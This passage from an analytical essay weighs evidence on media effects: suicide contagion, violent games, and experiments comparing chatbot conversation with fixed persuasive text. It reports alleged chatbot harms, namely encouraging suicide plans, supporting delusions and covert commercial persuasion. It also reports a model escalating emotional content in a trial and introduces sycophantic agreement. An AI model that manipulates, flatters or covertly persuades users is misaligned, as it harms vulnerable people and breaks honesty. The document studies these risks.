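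During those days the helpline received 9,915 more calls than forecast, an increase of 6.9%. There were also 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5% (interval 0.8% to 10.1%).

The evidence that calls rose is much stronger than the evidence that suicides fell. Calls rose significantly after each of the three events, but the fall in suicides was significant only when the researchers combined all three, an analysis they had planned in advance. It was no longer significant when they also included two smaller events, the release of the video and news coverage of the song's impact. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the song got people to phone for help and may have saved lives.

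Even so, the study matters for the comparison with chatbots because a recording with the same words for everyone apparently changed what thousands of people did, without responding to any of them. There is no equally good population study of the despairing songs that families have blamed in court, so we can't assume that McCollum's albums had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

### *Final Exit* and other books

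*Final Exit*, a bestseller published in 1991, recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. A national study of American deaths in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found that suicides by one recommended method rose 31%, from 334 in 1990 to 437 in 1991, and those by another rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. Suicides by other methods and the total number of suicides did not change. A report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (1993) had already described an increase in one of the methods in New York City.

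The most likely explanation is that the book influenced how some people died without much affecting how many did. On Lewis's view that the manner of a death matters, the book could still be among the causes of a death that would have happened that year anyway, though not under a but-for test based only on whether the person would otherwise have lived.

The unchanged total does not rule out a small number of additional deaths. The two increases add up to 274, less than 1% of the about 30,000 American suicides each year at the time, and ordinary yearly variation could hide an effect of that size. Comparing just two years also can't separate the book's influence from other changes.

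Research on novels is even scarcer. *The Werther effect revisited* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) used the Google Books collection to measure how often books dealt with suicide and compared this with American suicides from 1950 to 2000. Nonfiction predicted the yearly suicide rate, but fiction did not. A yearly average for all books can miss the effect of one novel on a few readers, and it can't show whether books influenced the suicide rate or authors were responding to it. There is still no good population evidence that any novel has caused a rise in suicides, including Goethe's, which gave the Werther effect its name.

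### Contagion and media guidelines

Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, used a model like those for infectious diseases to try to describe how suicidal thoughts and deaths spread. The model divides people into those who are not thinking about suicide, those who are, and those who have died and whose deaths still influence the living. People move between the first two groups for ordinary reasons, such as illness or loss, and through contact with someone else's suicidal thoughts or death.

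Shaman and colleagues fitted the model to suicides and weekly helpline calls in the United States around the deaths of Robin Williams in 2014 and of the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain, who died three days apart in 2018. They estimated that after Williams's death, people already thinking about suicide killed themselves in response to news of a suicide at three times the previous rate, and that other people started thinking about suicide in response to such news at more than a thousand times the previous rate, which had been very low. These rates returned to normal within about two weeks, but the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer.

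Shaman and colleagues' model assumes contagion, so it can't be evidence that contagion exists. They assumed that contagion causes 10% of suicides in normal times, near the top of the range that earlier research gave for suicide clusters among young people. They also used helpline calls to measure suicidal thoughts, but calls can rise simply because newspapers print the number. The effect's brief duration is more informative because it suggests that studies covering a few weeks capture most of the immediate effect.

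If harmful reporting causes deaths, better reporting should prevent some. Many countries have guidelines that ask journalists not to describe methods, sensationalize deaths or blame a single cause. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of what happened after countries introduced such guidelines. Journalists became about a third more likely to leave out the method, and they also got better at giving accurate information and avoiding simple explanations. Only three studies counted suicides. Their combined ratio was 0.97, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a substantial fall in suicides, no change or a modest rise.

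Austria had the largest fall of the three, and it was clearest in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Canada's results were less encouraging, and some journalists there had opposed the guidelines. This pattern fits the idea that the guidelines work where journalists follow them, but three studies are too few to establish it.

### From a population to one person

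A rate ratio can also give a rough answer about individual causation. Suppose 100 people would normally have died by suicide in a certain month. With a ratio of 1.13, 113 people die, and 13 of those deaths are excess. As a share of all the deaths that month, this is

(1.13 − 1) / 1.13 ≈ 0.115,

or about 12%. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.08 and 1.18, give 7% and 15%. For a ratio of *R*, the excess share is (*R* − 1)/*R*.

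In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. At a ratio of 2, there are 200 deaths where there would have been 100, so half are excess, and at any higher ratio more than half are. American courts have therefore often looked for a ratio above 2 when a case relies on population studies. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

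No pooled ratio for news or fiction is close to 2. If a family had only these figures as evidence, a court that applied the rule would find that the coverage probably did not cause their relative's death. It would find this for all 113 deaths, even though the coverage had caused about 13 of them. The McCollum case ended before this problem arose.

The 12% is an average, so evidence about a particular person can justify a higher or lower probability. Someone who had recovered from depression and became suicidal only after reading about a celebrity's death is more likely to be an excess case than someone who had written a farewell note the week before. For this reason, some courts accept ratios below 2 if other likely causes can be ruled out.

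The excess share also measures only the net change. Suppose coverage of a celebrity's suicide led to 20 deaths but prompted seven other people to seek help that saved them. The total would still be 113, but the coverage would have caused 20 of those deaths, or 18%. Similarly, if a man who would have died on the 25th read a news story and died on the 5th instead, the monthly total would not change, although the story may have determined when he died. So if the ratio of 1.13 is accurate, the coverage made a difference in at least 12% of the deaths. If publication bias has inflated the ratio, the true minimum is lower.

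### Who saw it, and who would have died later

The calculation so far assumes that the whole population saw the coverage. The studies use regional or national totals, which don't show whether any of the people who died had read the news story, watched the series or heard the song. If only some people had, the excess deaths must be concentrated among them.

The next table shows how much this matters if the coverage affected only people who saw it and they would otherwise have had the same risk as everyone else. The total stays at 113 deaths instead of 100.

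| Share of people who saw the coverage | Deaths expected among them | Actual deaths among them | Rate ratio for them | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 113 | 1.13 | 12% |
| 50% | 50 | 63 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 25% | 25 | 38 | 1.52 | 34% |
| 10% | 10 | 23 | 2.30 | 57% |

In the last row, the same national figures would put the ratio above 2 for someone who had seen the coverage. Coverage of a celebrity's death reaches a large part of the population, so the first rows are more realistic for news. A television series or an album may reach far fewer people, and its effect on them could be much stronger than a national ratio suggests. Without data on who saw or heard it, nobody can say which row applies. A chatbot company knows who used its product, but a rate ratio would also require an estimate of how many of those users would have died if they had not used it.

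Researchers can ask people what influenced them, though only those who survive can answer. Domaradzki describes research on an episode of *Casualty*, a British hospital drama, that portrayed deliberate self-harm. Hospital visits for the same kind of self-harm rose by 17% in the following week, and 20% of the patients questioned said the program had influenced their decision. Their answers connect the broadcast to particular people, but people in distress may not know what influenced them, and may find it easier to mention a television program than a quarrel at home.

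Experiments could establish who had been exposed to a story by showing it to some people and not to others. Ethical constraints largely rule this out when the outcome is death, and *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (2023) notes that experiments on the Werther effect are very rare.

Even a perfect record of who saw the coverage would not answer Durkheim's objection that these people would have killed themselves later anyway. Phillips rejected the objection, and in principle death statistics could test it. If a news story only brings deaths forward, a rise should be followed by an equal fall. But his counts stopped three months after each story, and the 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies that reported results only for periods longer than two months. If the 13 extra people would otherwise have died at various times over the next year, the later fall would be only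 about one death per 100 each month, too small to distinguish from normal variation. The method also counts one excess death whether the person lost a few months of life or 50 years.

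## Studies of violent entertainment and of playing against watching

Experimenters studying violent entertainment can decide who sees or plays the work, which avoids one problem of the suicide studies, but they have to measure outcomes much milder than death or assault. Video games are the most useful comparison with chatbots because they respond to the user, and a few experimenters have compared people who play a violent game with people who only watch it.

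### Three ways to look for an effect

In a typical laboratory experiment, some participants play a violent game and others a non-violent one, and then each gets a chance to do something unpleasant to another person. A committee of the American Psychological Association's media psychology division (APA Division 46) lists hot sauce, ice water and bursts of white noise among the usual measures. Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014), in *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, used chilli sauce to measure aggression in 101 people and found more of it after a violent game than after a neutral one. Because researchers assign the games at random, personality is unlikely to explain such a difference.

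Scoring is a weak point of the laboratory studies. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, note that more than 125 papers have used the most common laboratory task and that researchers have calculated its scores in more than 155 ways. With so many options, a researcher who expects an effect can usually find a score that shows one.

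Participants can also guess what the experimenter wants. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers hoped to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers expected no effect. Regular players appeared less aggressive when told that the researchers hoped to find an increase, perhaps to defend their hobby. Biases in these experiments could therefore hide a real effect as easily as create a false one.

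Long-term surveys measure behavior closer to ordinary life, such as fighting and bullying. Researchers ask young people which games they play and how they behave, then return weeks or years later to see whether those who played more violent games became more aggressive than their earlier behavior predicted. However, participants choose their own games, and aggressive teenagers may choose violent ones.

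Of the three kinds of evidence, only crime statistics measure serious violence directly. Researchers can compare recorded assaults or murders with game sales or film audiences, but, like the suicide totals, these figures don't show who had played the games or watched the films. A popular game could also reduce crime for a while by keeping young men at home.

The first kind of evidence is very different from the third. A study participant who pours too much hot sauce is doing a permitted task in a university building and risks nothing. In its 2015 resolution on games, quoted by Skeptoid, the APA acknowledged that the research had not focused on lethal violence.

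Even small effects could matter. Suppose aggressiveness follows a bell curve and only people more than three standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread) become violent, or about 135 people in 100,000. If games moved everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice in a classroom, the number would rise to about 187, or 38% more. But this assumes that murder is at the far end of the same scale as pushing and hot sauce, which the experiments can't establish. A rise of that size might be visible in crime figures. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply after the early 1990s while video games spread, but so much else changed that the trend is evidence only against a very large effect.

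### How large is the effect?

Most of these researchers report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve and *r* is 0.2, a teenager who plays more violent games than average has about a 56% chance of also being more aggressive than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At an *r* of 0.06, the chance is about 52%.

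The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman have been the most prominent defenders of the view that violent media have a harmful effect. According to their general aggression model, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, which makes aggressive feelings and acts more likely. Anderson and colleagues' *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003) called the evidence "unequivocal" and gave correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 for severe violence, though the evidence was clearest for film and television.

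Anderson also reported in 2004 that the better studies of games found larger effects (0.26) than the flawed ones (0.14). According to Przybylski and Weinstein, Hilgard and colleagues later reanalyzed data from this line of research and found especially strong signs of publication bias in the studies its researchers had rated best.

Estimates from long-term studies are lower. Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?* reported that Prescott and colleagues (2018) pooled two dozen studies and found a small increase in physical aggression among young people. The correlation was 0.078 after adjustment for other influences. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.034 to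 0.084.

These two results are nearly the same, but the researchers drew opposite conclusions. Prescott and colleagues thought the effect was meaningful. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a real link, since poor measurement alone can produce correlations of that size. They admit the threshold is debatable and mention that one reviewer wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

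Drummond and colleagues have stronger evidence than the threshold. They scored each study on good practice, such as using a standard measure of aggression, asking more than one person about the child, and registering the analysis plan in advance. Studies with higher scores found smaller effects, the reverse of Anderson's pattern, and for the best ones the correlation was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Studies that covered longer periods also found slightly smaller effects, which counts somewhat against the idea that harm builds up over years of play.

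Przybylski and Weinstein's own study is the best-known test with a plan registered in advance. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, used official age and content ratings to decide which games were violent, and asked a parent or other carer about each teenager's behavior over the past month. After adjusting for gender and self-reported aggression, they found a correlation of 0.01 (interval −0.08 to 0.10). The interval excludes the 0.21 they had taken from earlier surveys but includes both long-term estimates, so the study can't distinguish a tiny link from none.

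The adjustment has become the main point of dispute. Without it, the correlation was about 0.08. If aggressive teenagers seek out violent games, it was right to adjust for their aggressiveness. If the games had made them more aggressive, the adjustment removed part of the effect it was meant to measure, and a survey done only once can't show which came first. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) recoded the games, reanalyzed the same data without what it calls overcontrol, and reported a link after all. Miles-Novelo (2022) made a similar case in *Media effects research*, a dissertation that Anderson supervised. The criticism of the adjustment is reasonable, but the reanalysis came after the data and the first result were public, so its analysts had more freedom to choose methods that favored their view.

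*Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used game companies' records of playing time instead of relying on players' unreliable memories. It followed 2,580 players of two shooting games for six weeks. Playing an hour a day more than usual had almost no effect on how angry players said they felt over the next two weeks. However, the study measured feelings rather than behavior, the typical player was 33, and fewer than 3% of the people invited agreed to take part.

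Rival meta-analyses of violent video games agree more than the debate over them suggests. *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* compared the spread of the meta-analyses' results as well as the averages. Most effects were slightly above zero, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, and Mathur and VanderWeele, who wrote the comparison, concluded that the evidence favored a consistent but small harmful effect on aggressive behavior. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, still describes the findings as mixed and inconclusive.

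The APA's position is similar. In 2015 its task force linked violent games to aggression but found too little evidence about criminal violence, as Rhodes reported in *Violent games*. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey, 2020) reanalyzed the studies behind that report, and Ferguson said they were not sufficient to support even the claim about aggression. When the APA reviewed its resolution in 2020, it kept the "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, but said there was insufficient evidence that violent games cause violent behavior. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported this as "no causal link", a stronger claim than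 the APA made.

### Playing against watching

Most of these studies compare violent content with other content, so they can't show whether interactivity adds to the effect. Testing that requires comparing people who control the content with people who only watch the same content. We might expect players to be more affected because they choose each blow, the game rewards them with points or extra lives, and they may come to feel that they are the character.

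Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken (2008), in *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video*, compared playing a violent game with watching it among children aged 10 to 13 at two Dutch schools. Of the 56 children in the analysis, 20 played *Tekken*, a fighting game, for 15 minutes, 17 watched the same fights on a television behind a partition, and 19 played *Crash Bandicoot*, a non-violent game that students had rated as roughly similar to *Tekken* in action and frustration. The children then had a free play session with their class. At the end of the day they named classmates who had hit, teased, frightened or gossiped about someone, and the researchers counted only acts that the children considered deliberately hostile.

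Boys who had played *Tekken* behaved more aggressively than boys who had watched it, and a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The three groups of girls did not differ. Three earlier studies of children found no difference between playing violent games and watching violence. But Polman and colleagues argue that those studies used poorer measures, and that at least one compared a game with a television program that differed from it in other ways.

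This evidence is unusually realistic because it concerns real quarrels in a playground, but it is also fragile. The result depends on eight boys who played and ten who watched. A third of the children knew what the study was about, and the children themselves reported the aggression. The boys who had played *Tekken* were not significantly more aggressive than those who had played *Crash Bandicoot*. The *Crash Bandicoot* players seemed somewhat more aggressive than the boys who had watched *Tekken*, though that difference could also be chance. So playing any game may make boys more aggressive than sitting still while another child plays. A fourth group that watched the non-violent game would have helped to test this, but Polman and colleagues left it out because the groups were already small.

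Lin, a communication researcher, later ran two larger experiments with male students. In Lin's *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), 102 men played a violent game, watched a recording of it or watched comparable film scenes. Aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and physical arousal rose more in the players than in either group of viewers. In Lin's *Identification Matters* (2013), 169 men played or watched a violent or nonviolent game, a design that included the group missing from Polman and colleagues' study. Playing the violent game led to more aggressive feelings because players identified more with the character. But identification had not explained the difference in the first experiment, so the mechanism is uncertain. Both experiments measured immediate reactions, and aggressive feelings are further from violence than a playground fight is.

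Weber, Behr and colleagues (2020), in *Video game violence and interactivity*, built their own shooting game so that they could change one feature at a time. Overall, mild aggressive behavior was statistically equivalent after violent and non-violent versions, meaning any difference was smaller than earlier meta-analyses would predict. But violent content increased aggression when the game's interactivity matched the player's skill, and reduced it when it didn't. If this finding holds up, how well a game suits the player matters more than how interactive it is. However, the pattern is complicated and comes from a single experiment, so other researchers would need to repeat it.

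Other recent experiments give no sign that a more active or vivid medium always has a stronger effect. In *Effects of Behavioural Realism*, a test with 898 people, enemies who fell in a physically realistic way when shot did not bring more aggressive ideas to players' minds than enemies with pre-recorded deaths. In *Violent or competitive?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 90 adolescents texts, videos and games, and asked how much hot sauce they would put in someone's meal. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.2 after videos, 3.0 after texts and 2.9 after games. This is poor evidence about interactivity, because the text and video showed a parent abusing a child, while the violent game was the cartoonish *Plants vs. Zombies*.

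Together, the experiments make it plausible that playing a violent game arouses people more than watching it, at least briefly and among young men. The claim that playing also makes them behave worse depends largely on results from the 18 Dutch boys. None of these experiments compared players with watchers on serious violence.

### What a game responds to

Games and chatbots are both interactive, but they take in different kinds of input. *Tekken* registers which buttons the player presses and when, and applies fixed rules about which blows land. A boy who plays it after a beating at home gets the same fight as a boy who plays it after a birthday party, if they press the same buttons. The game doesn't respond to anything a player says about his day.

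A chatbot told the same thing could agree that the boy's father deserves to suffer, or ask whether the boy is safe. Players in an online game can respond to each other in this way over a headset, but those responses come from a person rather than the game. *Watching violent video games instead of playing them* (Lacko, 2024) reports an experiment on the commentary of streamers who broadcast their play. About 600 people saw the same two-minute clip of a violent game with aggressive commentary, gentler commentary or no streamer, and the commentary made no difference to their aggression. The commentary was recorded, so the streamer could not respond to viewers.

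The suggested mechanisms also differ. A violent game might make players more aggressive by letting them rehearse attacks and rewarding them for it. Families who blame chatbots usually allege other mechanisms, such as encouraging a plan, supporting a delusion or keeping someone from turning to other people. Only some role-play with a chatbot resembles rehearsal. The game studies also concern aggression toward others, so they have little bearing on suicide.

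These studies weaken the general argument that a medium must become much more dangerous when its audience takes part. Decades of research have not shown that interactivity turns the weak effects of violent entertainment into real-world violence. That is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that interactivity has this effect in chatbots. But it doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because the researchers tested control over a fictional fight, not replies to a person's own troubles.

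Sah and Peng (2019), in *How does interactivity in a video game render people susceptible?*, came a little closer to that by studying opinions. They had 111 people play or watch a hunting simulation and then read a news article that described hunting as either beneficial or harmful. Players were more likely than watchers to think of the hunt as a series of concrete actions, and people who thought of it that way agreed more with whichever article they had read. Playing may therefore have made people more open to a new idea, but the effect was indirect, and the idea came from a fixed text.

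An experimenter could copy the playing-and-watching design with a chatbot by letting one person hold a conversation and giving another the transcript. The reader would have no control over the conversation and would also be getting answers to someone else's problems. That second difference is important, and Polman and colleagues' study didn't have it. A child who watched *Tekken* couldn't control the fighter, but the fight was no more about the player than about him.

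## Experiments comparing conversation with fixed text

Researchers who study persuasion have come closer than game researchers to testing a chatbot against a book. They ask people for their opinion on an issue, have some of them talk with a chatbot and others read a text arguing for the same view, and then ask for their opinion again. In several of these experiments, the same language model produces both the conversation and the text, so the writer's skill is the same for both groups. But the readers get a separate text rather than a transcript of someone else's chat, so the two groups don't see the same words.

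Experiments comparing conversation with fixed text are fairly new. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most earlier research used simple one-off tasks, such as rating a single fixed message.

### Nine minutes of conversation against 200 words

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which was part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

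Two of the experiments also included people who only read a 200-word message. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message, which made it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. The messages therefore moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10, so a short, fixed text achieved roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

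It is less clear that responsiveness produced the rest. Nine minutes of conversation can contain far more material than 200 words, which most adults read in about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information, and that each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. If that rate applied here, ten extra claims would account for the whole three-point gap. A longer message might then have been as persuasive, if people had read all of it.

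A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

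The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. They also tested a version of the AI that could send only about 50 words at a time, at the speed of a person typing, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This slower AI still answered what each person had said, and its conversations had as many turns as before, but it lost 4.2 of its roughly 14 points. Limiting length and speed therefore made a larger difference than the whole gap between conversation and message in the 2025 experiments.

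Being able to reply doesn't make someone persuasive, either. In the same study, ordinary people moved opinions by only 4.7 points in conversation. The fixed messages of 2025 appear to have moved opinions more, although the issues and control groups differed.

One month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. That is still a large effect for nine minutes of talk about politics. But these figures cover only conversations, so they don't show whether the effect of a fixed message fades faster.

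### Comparisons that found little or no advantage

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, kept the two formats more alike. They studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had a screening test for bowel cancer. Some read a single message from GPT-4.1, and others talked to a chatbot running on the same model. Both versions were tailored to the person's age and gender, and both groups had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting.

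Willingness to take a stool test was about 13 points higher after the single message, and 14 points higher after the chat, than among people who saw no health message. Chatbot users chose to spend three more minutes on the conversation, but the extra time added almost nothing to its effect. However, the trial was too small to show that the two formats were equally effective. The stool-test data were compatible with a chatbot advantage of almost 5 points, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one in the political experiments. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, the chatbot's advantage was unlikely to be above 2 points.

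In another trial, fixed text did slightly better than a chatbot. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. One group read government leaflets of about 600 to 700 words. Two other groups had personalized conversations with a chatbot that had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. In its normal style, the chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation, which is longer than the leaflets.

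The leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the normal chatbot by 0.48, and a chatbot that wrote shorter messages by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect. The leaflets were polished official text and the chatbots improvised their replies, so the leaflets may have been better written. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups, which makes the comparison less reliable.

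In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 Hebrew speakers five questions about public policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. Participants then either read paragraphs written by a person or a bot, or discussed the questions with a person or a bot on the messaging app Telegram. They changed 18.4% of their answers after reading the bot's paragraphs and 19.2% after talking to it. They changed 21.2% after reading a person's paragraphs and 23.6% after talking to a person.

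With 50 people in each group, the study was too small to provide good evidence that the format makes no difference, although Havin and Kleinman interpret the result that way. A 41% advantage for conversation would have raised 18.4% to about 26%, a difference that a study this small could easily miss. They also counted changed answers in any direction, while the political experiments measured movement toward the chatbot's position.

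The advantage of conversation may depend on the subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to the model, which argued for one option, or turned over cards that also favored one option. The conversations changed people's views more than the cards did on investments and public policy. When people chose between two food supplements, the chatbot's advantage was much smaller, and one version was worse than the cards at strengthening a view.

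Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it dull and repetitive when discussing health. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary people. Given these health results and the trials on screening and vaccination, 41% or 52% is a poor guide to conversation in general. A chatbot's advantage depends partly on the quality of the text it is compared with, and a novel or song that people remember for decades is a stronger comparison than 200 words on housing policy.

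### Separating the format from the aim

In most of these experiments the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a chatbot without such instructions. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalog. Unknown to most participants, the researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to promote as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

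| How people chose | How the sponsored books appeared | Share who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Near the top of the results | 22.4% |
| Chatbot | First in the list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | Recommended in conversation | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade openly | Recommended, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | Recommended, with the intent concealed | 40.7% |

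Replacing the search engine with a chatbot added 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The instruction therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference between the search engine and the persuasive chatbot.

But the experiment had no search page with sales copy written to persuade, just as the Dutch playground study had no children who watched a non-violent game. A good blurb might have produced some of the 34 points without any conversation. The result shows that a chatbot with no sales aim had little effect on what people bought, but not that a persuasive chatbot is stronger than an equally persuasive text.

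Only 22% of participants who talked with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Yet the warning and labels reduced its success rate only from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance, so knowing the chatbot's aim gave people little protection. Participants also seemed to accept the choices as their own. About a third of people in every group chose to keep their book when offered a dollar for it, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more willing to give theirs up.

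How a company trains its model also affects how persuasive the model is. In the political experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, about the same as the gap between conversation and a fixed message. Hackenburg and colleagues also made some models more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive.

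The largest effect in these experiments comes from instructing a chatbot to persuade people. The disputed cases don't involve that, at least not in so direct a form, since nobody has suggested that a chatbot company instructs its product to talk people into suicide. But a company might give its chatbot another aim, such as keeping users talking, and the book experiment suggests that such an aim could have a large effect on what users do.

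### Responsiveness, personalization and warmth

A chat is usually longer, more responsive and more engaging than a text, so comparing the two tests several things at once. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating responsiveness by using conversation in every condition and varying what the chatbot could respond to. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with a chatbot that opposed their views. In half of the conversations, the chatbot also received data on their heart rate and pupil size at every turn, at first without their knowledge.

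People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with this extra information and in 26% of those without it. This is weak evidence that a more responsive chatbot is more persuasive, because the study had only 24 people and the chatbot with the sensors also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That chatbot asked fewer questions and sounded more assertive, which could explain the result even if the heartbeat data was useless. A better test would give both chatbots the same instructions and give one of them another person's heartbeat data.

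There is much more research on personalization, and the results conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also age, education, politics and other details. This added 0.43 points to the effect on average, and never as much as one point.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported a much larger figure from debates involving 820 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would come to agree with it more were 81.7% higher than in debates between two humans. If the chance had been 50% with a human, it would have been about 65% with GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, so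 they don't directly measure how much the personal information added. Even a small difference between two results can make one significant and the other not.

How the chatbot uses the information may explain some of the conflict. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three similar stocks, discuss them with an AI that favored a particular order, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. Matching its manner of speaking to their personality had no reliable effect. The recommendation and the evidence were the same throughout. People whose rankings moved further under the tailored arguments didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct.

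Someone's circumstances are directly relevant to how much financial risk to take, while age and education may have little to do with an opinion on railways. What a suicidal user tells a chatbot about his life is even more relevant to his decision, so the small average effect of personalization on political opinions may understate its effect in such a case. This is a guess based on one experiment about stocks, and no persuasion study has tested it.

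Personalization can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), 407 British participants read that experts wanted a large budget for flood risks in a fictional city, and a chatbot then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Some chatbots added greetings, praise and emojis, some explained the issue using examples from the participant's job or hobbies, and some did both. The plain chatbot lowered confidence in the experts most. Either addition alone weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100, but with both, the effect was roughly as large as the plain chatbot's. In all four groups, about 40% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it.

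So there is no good evidence that warmth, in the form of friendly phrases, helps persuade people. But the more relevant form of warmth is a relationship that develops through months of apparent affection, and a single conversation about flood barriers can't reproduce that by including an emoji.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people over a slightly longer period. Each person talked to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had information from a survey the person had filled in, and a third had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how useful and competent they thought it was, came mainly from talking to it repeatedly, whether or not it knew anything about them. But personalization affected how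 people sought advice and what they disclosed.

This counts against the idea that memory creates the bond with a chatbot, at least within a week. It also gives some support to treating availability as a separate influence, because repetition had effects without memory. However, in a two-day trial run the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and the researchers rightly changed its instructions in all three versions to prevent this. The change also removed the behavior that would have been most informative about harm.

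On this evidence, an instruction to persuade has the largest effect. Conversation itself often has a moderate effect, which may come partly from the amount of material. Personalization usually adds little but sometimes adds a lot. The evidence for responsiveness is the weakest relative to its importance in the argument about chatbots. Most of the results are averages, so when conversation did better, it may have influenced more people or influenced the same people more strongly. It would be a more robust cause only if it influenced more people.

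### Chatbots that agree

In the feedback model, a chatbot's effect depends on how strongly the user's state shapes the reply and how strongly the reply affects the user. Persuasion experiments measure only the reply's effect on the user, because they fix the chatbot's direction in advance. A sycophantic chatbot instead takes its direction from the user, and it may not change anyone's mind.

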